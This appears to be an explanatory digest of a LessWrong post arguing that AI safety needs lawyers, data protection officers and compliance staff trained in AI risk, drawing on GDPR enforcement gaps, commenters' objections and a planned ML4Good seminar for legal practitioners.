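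The LessWrong author, who is head of legal at the AI safety evaluations company EquiStamp, thinks this division of labour is a mistake. AI safety groups put most of their legal talent into research and advocacy, but once a law passes, company lawyers, privacy officers and compliance staff decide what it means in practice. The author expects that, at least until fines are imposed, staff who do not understand the risks the law is meant to address will follow its wording without serving its purpose.

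The author's main evidence is the GDPR, which requires many organisations to appoint an independent data protection officer with expert knowledge. In 2023, data protection authorities examined more than 17,000 responses about how the role worked and found officers who lacked enough resources or expertise, had conflicts of interest, or had no reporting line to top management. Enforcement was also weak. When noyb, Max Schrems's privacy group, reviewed more than 800 of its own complaints after five years, regulators had not decided 85.9% of them.

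The same privacy teams are now taking on AI. In an IAPP survey that the author cites, more than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building it on their privacy programs. Many of them then pursue the AIGP certification, which in the author's view leaves them largely unaware of the basics of AI safety. The author proposes training experienced practitioners, who already know how companies avoid rules, rather than relying only on recruiting committed graduates.

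The GDPR example supports only part of this argument. Training could fix the lack of expertise, but it would not give a data protection officer a bigger budget or a meeting with the chief executive. One commenter on the post, writing as a data protection officer, said that the role is advisory and that a company can listen to the advice and then ignore it. The case for training practitioners is therefore strongest where regulators enforce the law, because a well-informed warning then comes with the threat of a fine.

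Another commenter doubted that there is time, arguing that if very powerful AI arrives soon, decisions at a few leading developers will matter far more than compliance work at thousands of ordinary companies. The author replied that lawyers who advise banks, investors and telecoms companies can steer them towards safer AI products, and so move money away from careless developers. The commenter thought this would work too slowly, and the author acknowledged having a longer period in mind. Much of their disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance and how many companies will control it.

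In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights also argues that the field needs more lawyers. As a newcomer, the barrister first struggled with the amount of information and with working out which of it mattered.

ML4Good is trying to combine the two kinds of training. With EquiStamp's backing, the LessWrong author is helping it organise the European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, which will teach the fundamentals of AI safety to practising lawyers, data protection officers and compliance staff in terms they already use. Jarovsky teaches many of the same kinds of people, but her published course topics don't include the loss of control over advanced AI. A single lesson on it could reach practitioners who would not apply to an AI safety bootcamp.
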